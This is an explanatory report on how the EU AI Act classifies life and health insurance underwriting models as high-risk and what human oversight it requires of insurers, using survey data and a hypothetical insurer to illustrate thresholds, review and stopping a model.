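# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI in insurance underwriting

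## How insurers automate acceptance and pricing, and where a person can step in

Underwriting is the process of deciding whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, such as a higher premium or an exclusion for a known illness. Pricing uses rules and models to calculate the premium from the applicant's data. Underwriters used to review each application by hand. Software now does much of this work, and an applicant with a clean medical record may receive an offer that nobody at the insurer has looked at.

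Lawmakers and supervisors have responded by asking, in various forms, for people to oversee the software. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended in July 2026 by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) classifies systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, which subjects them to strict rules (European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority [EIOPA], 2025). How much an overseer can achieve depends heavily on the stage at which they are involved.

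### One application, from form to offer

Suppose a 42-year-old woman wants €200,000 of life cover for twenty years, to match her mortgage. She has never smoked and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her adviser fills in a form about her health, work and habits. In Britain, such advisers often use a portal, a website that sends one form to several insurers. Each insurer then applies its own underwriting rules and returns its own decision, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Structure of the UK pure protection market for retail customers* (2025). One insurer may therefore offer her cover immediately, while another asks for a doctor's report.

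The traditional American process requires an application form, a physical examination, and blood, urine and saliva samples, and can take a few months, according to *Accelerated Underwriting* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state regulators. Accelerated underwriting drops the examination. The insurer instead buys prescription histories, motor vehicle records and credit reports, runs models on them, and can finish in hours. If those data are not enough to judge the risk, the applicant goes back to the traditional process.

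The application then goes to the rules engine, a program that applies fixed if-then rules. Her blood pressure tablets trigger further questions about when she was diagnosed, her last reading, and any hospital stays. Depending on her answers, a rule may accept her at the standard rate, add a loading (a percentage on top of the premium), call for medical evidence, or send the case to a human underwriter (a referral). People wrote all these rules, so a person can read them and explain the outcome of a given case.

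Many insurers add a risk model, which reduces the data to a score. Suppose 1.0 is the standard risk of death at an applicant's age, and the insurer automatically accepts scores up to 1.5, refers those from there to 4.0 to an underwriter, and refuses anything higher. An applicant who scores 1.4 gets an offer at once, with a loading (an extra charge on the premium). If the limit for automatic acceptance were 1.3, an underwriter would read the file first. An acceptance, refusal or price that the insurer issues without anyone looking at the case is an automatic decision. The trade term is straight-through underwriting, or straight-through processing where the automation runs from data entry to final decision. The FCA finds automatic decisions more likely for simple products such as term assurance (life cover for a fixed number of years) than for income protection, which may need manual work.

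If the standard premium for her age, term and smoking status is €20 a month, a 40 per cent loading makes it €28. Only part of that covers the risk of death. The FCA calculated in its interim report, *Market study into the distribution of pure protection products to retail customers* (2026), that British insurers expected to pay out about 60 per cent of premiums in claims on term policies sold in 2024. Much of the rest goes on commission and running costs. The share of term policies with a risk-based rating like hers rose from 16 per cent in 2013 to 26 per cent in 2024, which the FCA attributes to more granular underwriting.

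### What kind of model does the work

The standard actuarial tool is the generalised linear model (GLM), a regression in which each factor has a visible effect on the predicted risk. In a common form, the logarithm of expected claims is a sum:

log(expected claims) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × smoker + …

The actuary estimates each coefficient b from past policies. The model adds the terms on a logarithmic scale, so each factor multiplies expected claims. A coefficient of 0.7 for smoking means that a smoker's expected claims are about twice (e^0.7) those of an otherwise identical non-smoker. An actuary who doubts that figure can compare it with mortality statistics and change it. But a GLM contains only the patterns someone put into it. If smoking and diabetes together raise claims by more than the two multipliers imply, the model will underestimate claims for people with both until someone adds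 a term for the combination.

A machine-learning model can pick up such combinations from the data without anyone specifying them. The main type in life underwriting is the ensemble, which pools many simple models. In one widespread version, the program grows a small decision tree to predict claims, then a second tree to predict the first one's errors. It continues this way for perhaps several hundred trees and adds up their outputs. The result often predicts better than a GLM, but it has no single number for the effect of smoking, because that effect depends on the path an applicant takes through every tree. Analysts can estimate afterwards how much each factor contributed to a score. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo on 93 US health insurers, lists a review of such estimates (SHAP values) among the steps in one monitoring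 process. These estimates help, but they are a reconstruction of the score and much less direct than reading a coefficient.

US life insurers use different types of models for underwriting and pricing, and people play different roles in each. The insurers described their models in May and June 2023 for the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. For automated approval and denial, they listed ensembles 35 times and regression 12 times. For setting pricing assumptions, they listed ensembles twice and regression 13 times, with another 12 entries that were mostly generalized linear models. Of 54 entries for approval and denial, 29 ran with no human intervention and 11 suggested an answer to a person who then decided. Of 47 entries for pricing assumptions, 5 ran with no human intervention and 24 made suggestions.

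Staff use pricing models to help build the tariff, and software then applies it to every applicant without a person checking each price. The FCA observes that insurers in this market do not set premiums at the point of sale. Anyone who wants to influence a price therefore usually has to do so before the customer applies.

Insurers also use language models to summarise medical files. A doctor's report can run to dozens of pages of letters, test results and consultation notes. The model extracts diagnoses, dates, readings and medicines, puts them in order and drafts a summary for the underwriter. The underwriter still formally makes the decision, but she works from a file that software has prepared. If the summary omits a visit to a cardiologist, or includes one that never took place, she will find out only by checking the original pages. US regulators have had to consider whether their examinations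 of insurers' AI should cover such tools. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), the life insurers' trade body proposed excluding algorithms that make no autonomous decisions from a tool for these examinations. The working group kept them in because they influence the decisions people make.

### How far automation has gone

EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, which includes language models, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the uses they reported, 64 per cent were back-office tools, including data extraction from medical reports and assistants for underwriters. Insurers named hallucination, meaning inaccurate output, as the top risk. Only 84 of the 957 reported uses involved agents, systems that carry out tasks with more autonomy, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*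 (2026), a law firm's summary. Insurers expect agents to spread into underwriting in three to five years. For now, they still treat a "human in the loop" as a core principle, according to Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), another legal summary. None of these figures covers life underwriting separately, so they don't show how many underwriters already work from machine-written summaries.

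In its 2024 digitalisation report, EIOPA found that 24 per cent of European life insurers and 50 per cent of non-life insurers used older kinds of AI somewhere in their business, mostly models that learn from labelled past data.

American figures look higher. The NAIC (2023) reported that 94 of 161 insurers in the 2023 life survey used AI, planned to or were exploring it. Underwriting accounted for 34 per cent of the models in use and pricing for 18 per cent. Of the 49 companies that answered the NAIC on automated approval or denial, 35 were using, planning or exploring it, and 29 had it in production. Among health insurers, 84 per cent told the NAIC (2025) that they currently use AI in some capacity.

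Part of the gap with Europe is probably definitional. Both American surveys counted GLMs, which actuaries used long before anyone called them AI, and the life survey left out fixed scorecards. The health figure also covers fraud detection, marketing and other uses. It is hard to interpret on pricing because Humphreys reports that no company had put a model into production to calculate rating factors, yet a table in the same memo gives 37 per cent in production for "product pricing and plan design". The trend towards automation is clearer than its current extent. The FCA reports that many insurers in Britain are investing in technology to fully automate underwriting at the sales stage, and that firms are exploring AI for the same work.

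### Where a person can act

A person can first step in before the insurer deploys the model. A validator can run it on old applications whose outcomes the insurer already knows, compare its errors across groups of applicants, and refuse to release the model.

The person who sets the thresholds affects how many applications an underwriter reviews, without looking at any individual case. Lowering the threshold for automatic acceptance from 1.5 to 1.3, for example, sends more applications to an underwriter. Insurers have a financial reason to raise it instead, because automatic processing is cheaper and faster. Some firms and other interested parties told the FCA that automatic processing can also weaken choice for customers with vulnerabilities who are "not as easy to process".

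On a single case, the underwriter who receives a referral can accept, refuse, add a loading or ask for more evidence. If a model has already proposed an answer, she can override it with her own. A complaint gives someone a second chance to do this, but few people complain. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,143 complaints about these products in 2024, covering every stage of the product's life, including claims. It upheld 515. There were 13.8 million policies in force, by the FCA's count. An applicant may also not know that a wrong entry in a third-party database caused the refusal. NAIC staff concluded that most of the life insurers using these models had no process for consumers to dispute the data, although a clear majority had one for medical data.

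The last option is to stop the model and either go back to an earlier version or send every case to underwriters. This is the most powerful intervention and the most expensive, because applications keep arriving while the model is stopped.

A person can step in by reviewing cases or by overseeing the model. Case review means checking individual decisions, whether on referral, in a sample or after a complaint. Model oversight means controlling the model, its thresholds and whether it stays in use. An underwriter reviewing cases may notice that a doctor's letter contradicts the form, but she is unlikely to notice that the model refuses slightly too many people with diabetes, because each refusal looks plausible by itself. The person overseeing the model doesn't see the letter but can see the pattern of refusals in the totals.

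Insurers vary in how much they check their models. Among the health insurers that responded to Humphreys, 63 tested the outcomes of their algorithms for bias and 21 did not; 63 tested for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data, and 25 did not; 59 audited their models and 25 did not. In the life survey, only 39 of 94 companies tracked which contracts they had issued with AI and which had gone through full underwriting. The NAIC staff thought that many of the others probably kept such records by hand. An insurer that keeps no such records cannot later compare the claims of the two groups, which is the most direct way to check whether its automatic acceptances were sound.

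### An invented insurer

Halden Life, a hypothetical insurer, receives 100,000 life applications a year. It automatically accepts 70,000 and refuses 5,000, and it refers the other 25,000 to underwriters.

Three-quarters of Halden's cases get no human review. The rest are referred to underwriters, at a rate of 100 a day over 250 working days. Ten underwriters would each have ten files a day, or 45 minutes per file in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If Halden stopped using its model and sent them every case, they would have about eleven minutes per file. Changing the threshold to refer one per cent of all applications instead of accepting them automatically would affect 1,000 people and add four files to the daily 100.

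### The argument for requiring oversight

One can want a human decision for its own sake, out of respect for the person who applies. The more usual case for an oversight requirement is that it leads to better decisions, and that case rests on five premises:

1. The models make errors that matter, such as refusing people whom the insurer should have covered or charging them too much.
2. A reviewer can detect those errors with the information and time available.
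3. The reviewer has the power to change the outcome.
4. The reviewer will use that power, rather than defer to the machine out of habit (automation bias) or for fear of the consequences.
5. The changes do more good than harm.

"Reviewer" here covers both the underwriter handling a single file and the person in charge of the model, and a premise may hold for one but not the other. The argument depends on all five premises. For example, a reviewer can only help an applicant affected by an error if they both spot the error and have the authority to correct it.

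A reviewer corrects a wrong refusal only by detecting the error, having the power to act, and acting, so the success rates at each step multiply. Suppose Halden has a person check all 5,000 automatic refusals, of which 200 are wrong. If the reviewer detects 60 per cent of the errors, has the power to act in 90 per cent of those cases, and acts in half of the cases where that is possible, 54 applicants get the cover they should have had (200 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the same reviewer also overturns one per cent of the 4,800 correct refusals, that adds 48 new mistakes. Halden and these rates are invented, and similar numbers of corrections and new mistakes need not mean similar harm. A wrong refusal can leave a family without protection, while a wrong acceptance costs the insurer money and, through premiums, its other customers.

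## Which underwriting models EU law treats as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so an insurer needs to know how a model is classified before it can tell whether the model needs an overseer. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, is responsible for classifying it. The deployer is whoever uses the system. An insurer that builds and uses its own underwriting model is both provider and deployer.

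The provider has to answer four questions, in this order:

1. Is the model an AI system as the Act defines one?
2. Is it intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance?
3. If so, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
4. Does the model profile people? If it does, no exemption is available.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, addresses each question with examples. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, companies could comment until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. That version had apparently not appeared by early December, so some of the answers may still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only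 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from them, so an insurer that reads the Act differently should document its reasons.

### How insurance came onto the list

The Commission's 2021 proposal listed credit scoring but not insurance. The Council and the European Parliament added life and health insurance during the negotiations. The reason, given in Recital 58 of the Act's preamble, is that these systems can affect a person's livelihood and that flawed ones can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination.

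Much of the resistance to the high-risk label has been about cost and overlap with existing rules. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) lists the label's requirements as a quality management system, data governance, human oversight, testing, documentation, logs and monitoring. Insurers must already comply with Solvency II (the EU's rules on their capital and governance), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a separate regulation on digital resilience, and the Association asked how the new duties would fit with these. It also objected that the high-risk category could include statistical methods that actuaries have long used and understand well. Other industries mainly wanted more time, and more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after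 delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Whether the model is an AI system

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model that an insurer freezes after training can still meet the definition.

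The ensembles that life insurers use for automatic acceptance are clearly AI systems, because they learn from past cases how to score an application. Language models are also AI systems. If people wrote all of a rules engine's rules, it is probably not an AI system, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The European Commission notes that automated decision-making does not by itself bring software under the Act, so a rules engine can fall outside it even if it refuses thousands of applicants a year without human supervision.

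Generalized linear models (GLMs) are harder to classify. An actuary chooses the factors, but a computer estimates their weights from data. Actuaries and their supervisors are still debating with the Commission whether EU law treats these models as high-risk.

### What the model is for

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" (people, not companies) in life and health insurance. The European Commission reads the "and" as "or", so a system that does either task is covered. A model that only scores applicants is high-risk even if the premium comes from a separate table, because the score alone can lead to a refusal.

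On this reading, risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or on what terms, including exclusions, deductibles and limits. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. A model is covered even if it only provides information for a potential decision, at any point from the application to a later change in the policy's terms.

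Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider gives it in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that demonstrates a scoring tool on life insurance applicants can't avoid the classification by excluding life insurance in its terms of service. The European Commission also warns deployers that they can become providers. An insurer that uses a general-purpose language model to assess life insurance applicants changes the model's purpose and takes on the provider's obligations.

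A motor pricing model is not on the high-risk list, because point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance. This is true even if the model is more opaque than the insurer's life models or adds hundreds of euros to a young driver's premium. EIOPA's 2025 Opinion on AI covers it instead. However, the European Commission counts accident and sickness cover as health insurance because they usually pay for medical treatment, although EU law classes both as non-life. If the motor insurer also sells drivers a personal accident policy, a model that prices that policy would probably be high-risk. Private long-term care insurance also counts as health insurance, as does private health insurance that only tops up a public system.

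A model that predicts costs for a whole group also counts as high-risk. One of the Commission's two examples of a high-risk system estimates a risk group's annual medical cost, then adds expenses and a profit margin to set each member's premium. It need not evaluate any one member's health. However, the Commission excludes AI for designing life insurance products, even if it recommends pricing models for particular types of customer, as long as nobody uses it to assess or price individual cases. The difference seems to be whether the output determines someone's premium or only informs what the insurer decides to sell.

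Many life pricing models fall between those two examples. They help staff set assumptions, such as expected death rates, which an actuary may adjust before they go into the tariff. The Commission's broad definition of pricing suggests that such a model is high-risk, but its product design example suggests that it is not. This is one of the points on which insurers most need the final version to be clearer.

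Credit life cover pays off a loan if the borrower dies. It is life insurance, so it is on the high-risk list even when a bank sells it as part of the loan. The Commission adds that the risk assessment for this cover may take the form of a credit score, even though the insurer is covering the borrower's death rather than a missed payment.

Insurers also use risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold, a use that Recital 58 excludes from the high-risk class. A model that both calculates capital and assesses or prices individuals is high-risk, the European Commission explains, because one listed purpose is enough. If the insurer runs two separate systems, only the one that assesses or prices individuals is high-risk, even if one feeds the other. The two uses are hard to separate in practice. Under Article 120 of Solvency II, an insurer with its own capital model is expected to use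 it widely in running the business, and pricing is an obvious use. Whether the insurer has one system or two therefore depends on a case-by-case assessment of the software, its objectives, inputs and outputs, and its links to other systems.

The treatment of investment-linked life policies is hard to defend. The Commission defines life insurance by the classes in Annex II of Solvency II, which include life insurance linked to investment funds. It then excludes "insurance-based investment products", policies whose value at maturity or on surrender depends on the markets, without giving a reason. Such a policy can carry a large death benefit, and the insurer may ask the same health questions as for term cover. A model built only for these policies would not be high-risk, but the same model would be if the insurer also intended it for term cover.

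By contrast, the Commission includes personal pensions so far as they can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), an association of pension funds, replied that point 5(c) doesn't mention pensions, that guidance can't add to the law, and that the condition about livelihood gives no clear legal boundary. It has a good case on the wording of the Act. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the Actuarial Association's response, in which the actuaries asked more generally for classification to follow the substance of the risk and not the product's legal form. Their request was about the boundary between life or health cover and other insurance, but it would also help with investment-linked policies.

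### Why adding a reviewer makes no difference

If Halden Life, the hypothetical insurer, required an underwriter to sign off on every decision its model proposes, the model would still be high-risk. According to the European Commission, the classification depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change.

Exempting systems that have a human reviewer would also be circular, because Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An insurer could avoid the article's oversight rules by adding a reviewer, and no rule in the Act would then govern whether that reviewer had the time, training or authority to oversee the system effectively. Point 5(c) therefore makes no distinction between a model that refuses applicants on its own and one that only makes suggestions to an underwriter.

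Human involvement matters in a more limited way, as evidence of what the software does. If an underwriter does the whole assessment and the software only files the paperwork, this helps the provider show that the software's task is procedural or preparatory. The provider needs such evidence to claim an exemption.

### The exemptions, and how profiling removes them

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed purpose but does not materially influence the decision. Meeting any one of four conditions is enough:

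- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type or detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by making the wording of an underwriter's decision letter clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review.
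- It performs a preparatory task before the assessment begins, such as indexing a file or making it searchable.

Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, though the European Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly. For example, an AI tool that checks an underwriter's decision and proposes a substantially different one is not "improving" finished work. A tool that ranks documents or labels them as more or less useful is not procedural either. A provider that claims an exemption still has to register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the July 2026 amendment, only shortened the list of details to file.

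An AI system that profiles people can't qualify for any of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, economic situation or behaviour. Most underwriting models meet this definition. For example, a model that scores an applicant's risk of death uses personal data to evaluate that applicant's health, so its provider can't rely on an exemption, however small a part the score plays in the final decision.

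In the Commission's view, sorting people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the purpose involves a prediction or a judgement. An insurer that sorts applications by age to predict claims is therefore probably profiling, while one that does so to send them to the right team probably is not. The Commission's examples come from customs and recruitment, and Hadjistyllis asked for practical guidance on how the rule works in individual pricing.

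An AI system can also profile the insurer's own staff. Software that searches finished files for refusals inconsistent with earlier ones may be exempt under the third condition. If it also evaluates the underwriters who made those refusals, it profiles them and loses the exemption. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a similar tool that evaluates recruiters.

### A language model that reads medical records

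Language models that prepare medical files for underwriters are where the exemptions matter most. The answer depends on how much the model does.

At its simplest, document-processing software converts a scanned doctor's report into text, files the pages under fixed headings and marks exact duplicates. The European Commission finds that software doing nearly the same tasks for visa applications could be exempt from high-risk classification, provided that it does not hide documents, label them as useful or less useful, or suggest next steps.

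A summary is more doubtful. To reduce forty pages to one, the model must omit most of the file, and selecting what to omit is close to deciding what is useful. The Commission's example of a preparatory tool gives an official general references, such as the relevant legal provisions, without analysing the case at hand, which is all that a summary of one woman's medical history covers. However, Recital 53's examples of a narrow procedural task include turning unstructured data into structured data. A list of every diagnosis, reading and prescription in date order, each linked to its page, fits that description fairly well.

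The definition of profiling supports a similar distinction. A model that only copies out an applicant's blood pressure reading does not evaluate her. If it adds that her blood pressure is "poorly controlled", and no doctor wrote that, it has evaluated her health. The case for exemption is therefore decent for plain extraction but much weaker for free-form summaries.

If the same model ends its summary with a recommendation to accept the applicant with a 40 per cent loading, it is high-risk, with little room for argument. The Commission treats a specific recommendation as decisive for the assessment, not preparatory to it, and the model has to evaluate the applicant's health to make one. This applies even if the underwriter is free to ignore the recommendation.

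### Several components, one system

Few of these tools run alone. At Halden, one model might extract readings from doctors' reports, a second might use them to calculate a risk score, and a rules engine might compare the score with the threshold for automatic acceptance. Taken separately, the extraction model could be exempt, and the rules engine might not be an AI system.

The European Commission would classify the whole arrangement as a single high-risk system, because its parts jointly influence the decision on an individual. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk classification by dividing a scoring model into modules that would not qualify individually. It also makes practical sense, because if the first model misreads 130 as 180, the second will produce a wrong score even if it works correctly, and someone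 who oversees only the second may never find out why.

A component stays outside the high-risk system if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed or structure outputs that materially influence an individual case. An archive that underwriters search by hand might meet that test. A tool's classification can therefore change without any change to the tool. When Halden connects its extraction model to the risk score, the model becomes part of a high-risk system, and Halden may well be that system's provider because it combined the two.

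### Should GLMs stay out?

A generalised linear model (GLM) that prices individual life cover clearly has a purpose that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, and the Act's exemptions don't apply because the model profiles people. It could fall outside the high-risk category only if it doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) argues that lawmakers designed the high-risk class for opaque and autonomous systems, and that generalised linear models (GLMs) are neither, since an actuary can read and correct every coefficient. It makes the same case for generalised additive models (GAMs), which resemble GLMs but let the effect of a factor follow a curve, so that risk can rise slowly with age at 40 and quickly at 70. Hadjistyllis adds Cox models, which estimate the time until an event such as death, and mortality tables. Solvency II already requires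 insurers to have an actuarial function as a professional check, and the Association wants that function's sign-off to count as the human oversight the Act requires.

In 2025 the Actuarial Association of Europe asked only that GLMs not be treated as high-risk by default. It accepted the label for GLMs that directly determine access, pricing or coverage, such as one that sets life insurance premiums. By July 2026 the profession was asking for all GLMs to be excluded from the definition, whatever their use.

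Supervisors partly agreed with the actuaries. The Actuarial Association of Europe reported in April 2026 that EIOPA had proposed an amendment to the Act that would have excluded GLMs and GAMs "under human supervision". Parliament and the Council did not include it in the July amendment. EIOPA addressed its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) to the Commission two days after the date of that regulation. The Commission can interpret the definition in its final guidelines, but it can't use them to add an exception that the legislators left out.

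The legislators may have been silent because they wanted GLMs to remain covered, or because they thought GLMs were never AI systems and needed no exclusion. The actuaries have some support in the Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, which exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression on the ground that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

A generalized linear model (GLM) fits the AI Act's definition of an AI system well, because a computer infers the coefficients from past policies and the model then predicts a new applicant's claims. A mortality table that somebody looks up by age is a much better candidate for exclusion, since using it involves no inference. If past data make people in some occupation look riskier than they are, a GLM will also overcharge them just as an ensemble would. The GLM's coefficients make this error easier to find,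 but a person still has to check them.

The "human supervision" condition would also make a reviewer's presence part of the test for whether a model is high-risk, an approach the Commission rejects for every other system. It would be hard to say where a GLM stops being simple, because an actuary can add hundreds of combined factors to one, or fit it to imitate the output of an ensemble, and the result is still formally a GLM. The Association may emphasize "standalone" techniques for this reason, but that does not resolve the problem with human supervision.

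The transparency of a generalised linear model (GLM) seems a better reason to lighten the duties than to remove them. A GLM is easier to check than an ensemble, so overseeing it should take less work and be more effective. Until the Commission or a court decides whether the Act covers GLMs, an insurer that prices life cover with one takes a risk by assuming that it doesn't.

The American life insurers that the NAIC surveyed relied mainly on regression and GLMs for pricing assumptions and on ensembles for automated approval and denial. If European life insurers are similar, excluding regression and GLMs would take many pricing models out of the high-risk category but would not change the status of most models that accept or refuse applicants.

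### When the rules start, and which models they miss

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

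The standards are late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, so many companies would rather wait for one. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for draft guidelines on classification.

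Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The Commission's May draft still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the amendment has replaced. Private insurers have no later deadline for bringing unchanged models into compliance. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, which may affect some health insurers under public law.

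The exception also applies to the product, not only to the buyer. According to the amendment's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market or went into service. A vendor that supplies one insurer with a scoring model in 2027 can keep selling that model to others in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

It is unclear which changes to an underwriting model count as significant. Replacing a GLM with an ensemble surely counts. Re-estimating the coefficients each year on new claims data might not, and adding prescription records as a data source could be judged either way. Raising the threshold for automatic acceptance doesn't change the model, but it can change the outcome for many applicants. For credit models, the European Commission refers banks to their capital rules, which define a material change.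 It offers no comparable test for models used to decide who gets life cover.

Insurers thus have a reason to put new models into service before December 2027 and to change them as little as possible afterwards. This is a problem for oversight, because a model that nobody updates may drift. Retraining would help, but if it counts as a significant change, the insurer must meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment.

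## What EU law requires of those who oversee a high-risk model

Two articles of the AI Act deal directly with oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people. Both articles bind companies. The underwriter or actuary who oversees the system has no duties of her own under the Act, though her contract may well impose some.

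Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the July 2026 changes. These changes soften a general duty on staff knowledge of AI and simplify the impact assessment, but leave the wording on oversight as it was in 2024.

### What the provider has to build

A high-risk system must come with an interface that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. A vendor whose model returns only "accept" or "refuse" would struggle to meet this requirement, because the insurer could not tell a sound refusal from a bad one.

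Oversight under Article 14 must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This protects applicants, such as a woman whom the model refuses because of a disability that barely affects her life expectancy. It does not cover the insurer's losses from a model that charges too little, which the insurer already has good reason to prevent. Oversight must also address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an underwriter using a mortality score to assess income protection. The score is unsuitable for this because conditions such as back pain can keep people off work without shortening their lives.

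The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A mortality model could automatically refer any applicant whose data is unlike its training data to an underwriter. Reading a sample of refusals each month is a job for the insurer because it employs the underwriters and holds the files. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A model that refuses people on its own therefore needs stricter oversight than the same model advising an underwriter, but the Act does not specify how much stricter.

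### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that gives the overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The person overseeing the model must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A normal reading of 5 becomes 193, and the model at Halden Life, a hypothetical insurer, begins refusing healthy people. An underwriter might spot the strange number if the file reaches her. Someone watching the daily refusal rate would probably notice the problem within a day or two, provided the system displays the rate and she knows what is normal.

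The person overseeing the model must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations to people. This applies to an underwriter who sees the word "decline" before she opens the medical file. It is the weakest of the five requirements as drafted, because a provider could argue that an on-screen warning satisfies it. Whether being aware of the bias makes people less prone to it is a separate empirical question.

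Interpreting the output correctly is difficult. A score of 1.4 means that the model predicts mortality 40 per cent above the standard for the applicant's age, not a 1.4 per cent chance of death. The score alone doesn't show whether the extra risk comes from blood pressure or from an unusual combination of harmless details. An actuary can identify the source from a GLM's coefficients, but for an ensemble she has to rely on estimates. Article 14 refers to the interpretation tools "available", so it doesn't seem to rule out a model merely because those tools are imperfect.

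The overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In life underwriting, an underwriter disregards a score when she puts it aside and assesses the file from scratch, and overrides it when she replaces a proposed loading with the standard rate. Halden reverses a refusal when it writes to the applicant again with an offer. For the 75,000 applications a year that Halden decides automatically, only reversal is possible, because nobody looks at the case beforehand. Reversal works better for refusals than for acceptances, because Halden can always make an offer to someone it refused, but it generally can't take back a policy from an honest customer because the model scored her risk too low.

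Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system or stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe state is less obvious for an underwriting model than for a factory robot, which is usually safe when off. Switching off the model would leave people with new mortgages waiting for cover. If Halden sent every application to its ten underwriters, they would have about eleven minutes per file instead of 45. It might be safer to return to last year's model, or to let the rules engine accept plainly healthy applicants and refer everyone else. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so somebody has to choose one before it is needed.

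### Whether a person must see every case

Neither article requires a person to look at every application. The best evidence that lawmakers did not intend such a requirement is Article 14(5), which explicitly requires people to check individual results, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Under that rule, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it.

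Spain's AI supervisor reads the Act in a similar way. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) notes that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It describes two alternatives: people can intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor how it runs, or control its overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. It adds that, other things being equal, a system needs more testing and governance the less oversight a person can exercise, which matters for automatic underwriting.

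The more natural reading of the AI Act is that it permits automatic decisions as long as somebody monitors the model, can access any individual case and has the power to change the result. Some errors show up only in the file, such as a doctor's letter that contradicts the form, and an overseer can't catch these in refusals she never sees. That is a good reason to check refusals, or a decent sample of them, but not to read all 70,000 of Halden's automatic acceptances. Data protection law restricts automatic decisions separately, so an insurer that satisfies Article 14 may still breach it.

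### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these four terms. "Necessary" presumably means necessary for the task, so the five abilities listed in Article 14 set a minimum for all four.

Under Recital 91, competence has to include an adequate level of AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. That is unlikely to be enough for overseeing a life insurance model. An overseer also needs to be able to read a cardiologist's letter to tell whether a score of 3.2 is absurd, and needs some experience with loss ratios and error rates to interpret the model's aggregate results.

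An insurer must still give its overseers' jobs to people with the competence those jobs require, although the July amendment relaxed the AI literacy duty for staff in general. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee any individual's level. Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites the compliance burden, particularly on smaller companies.

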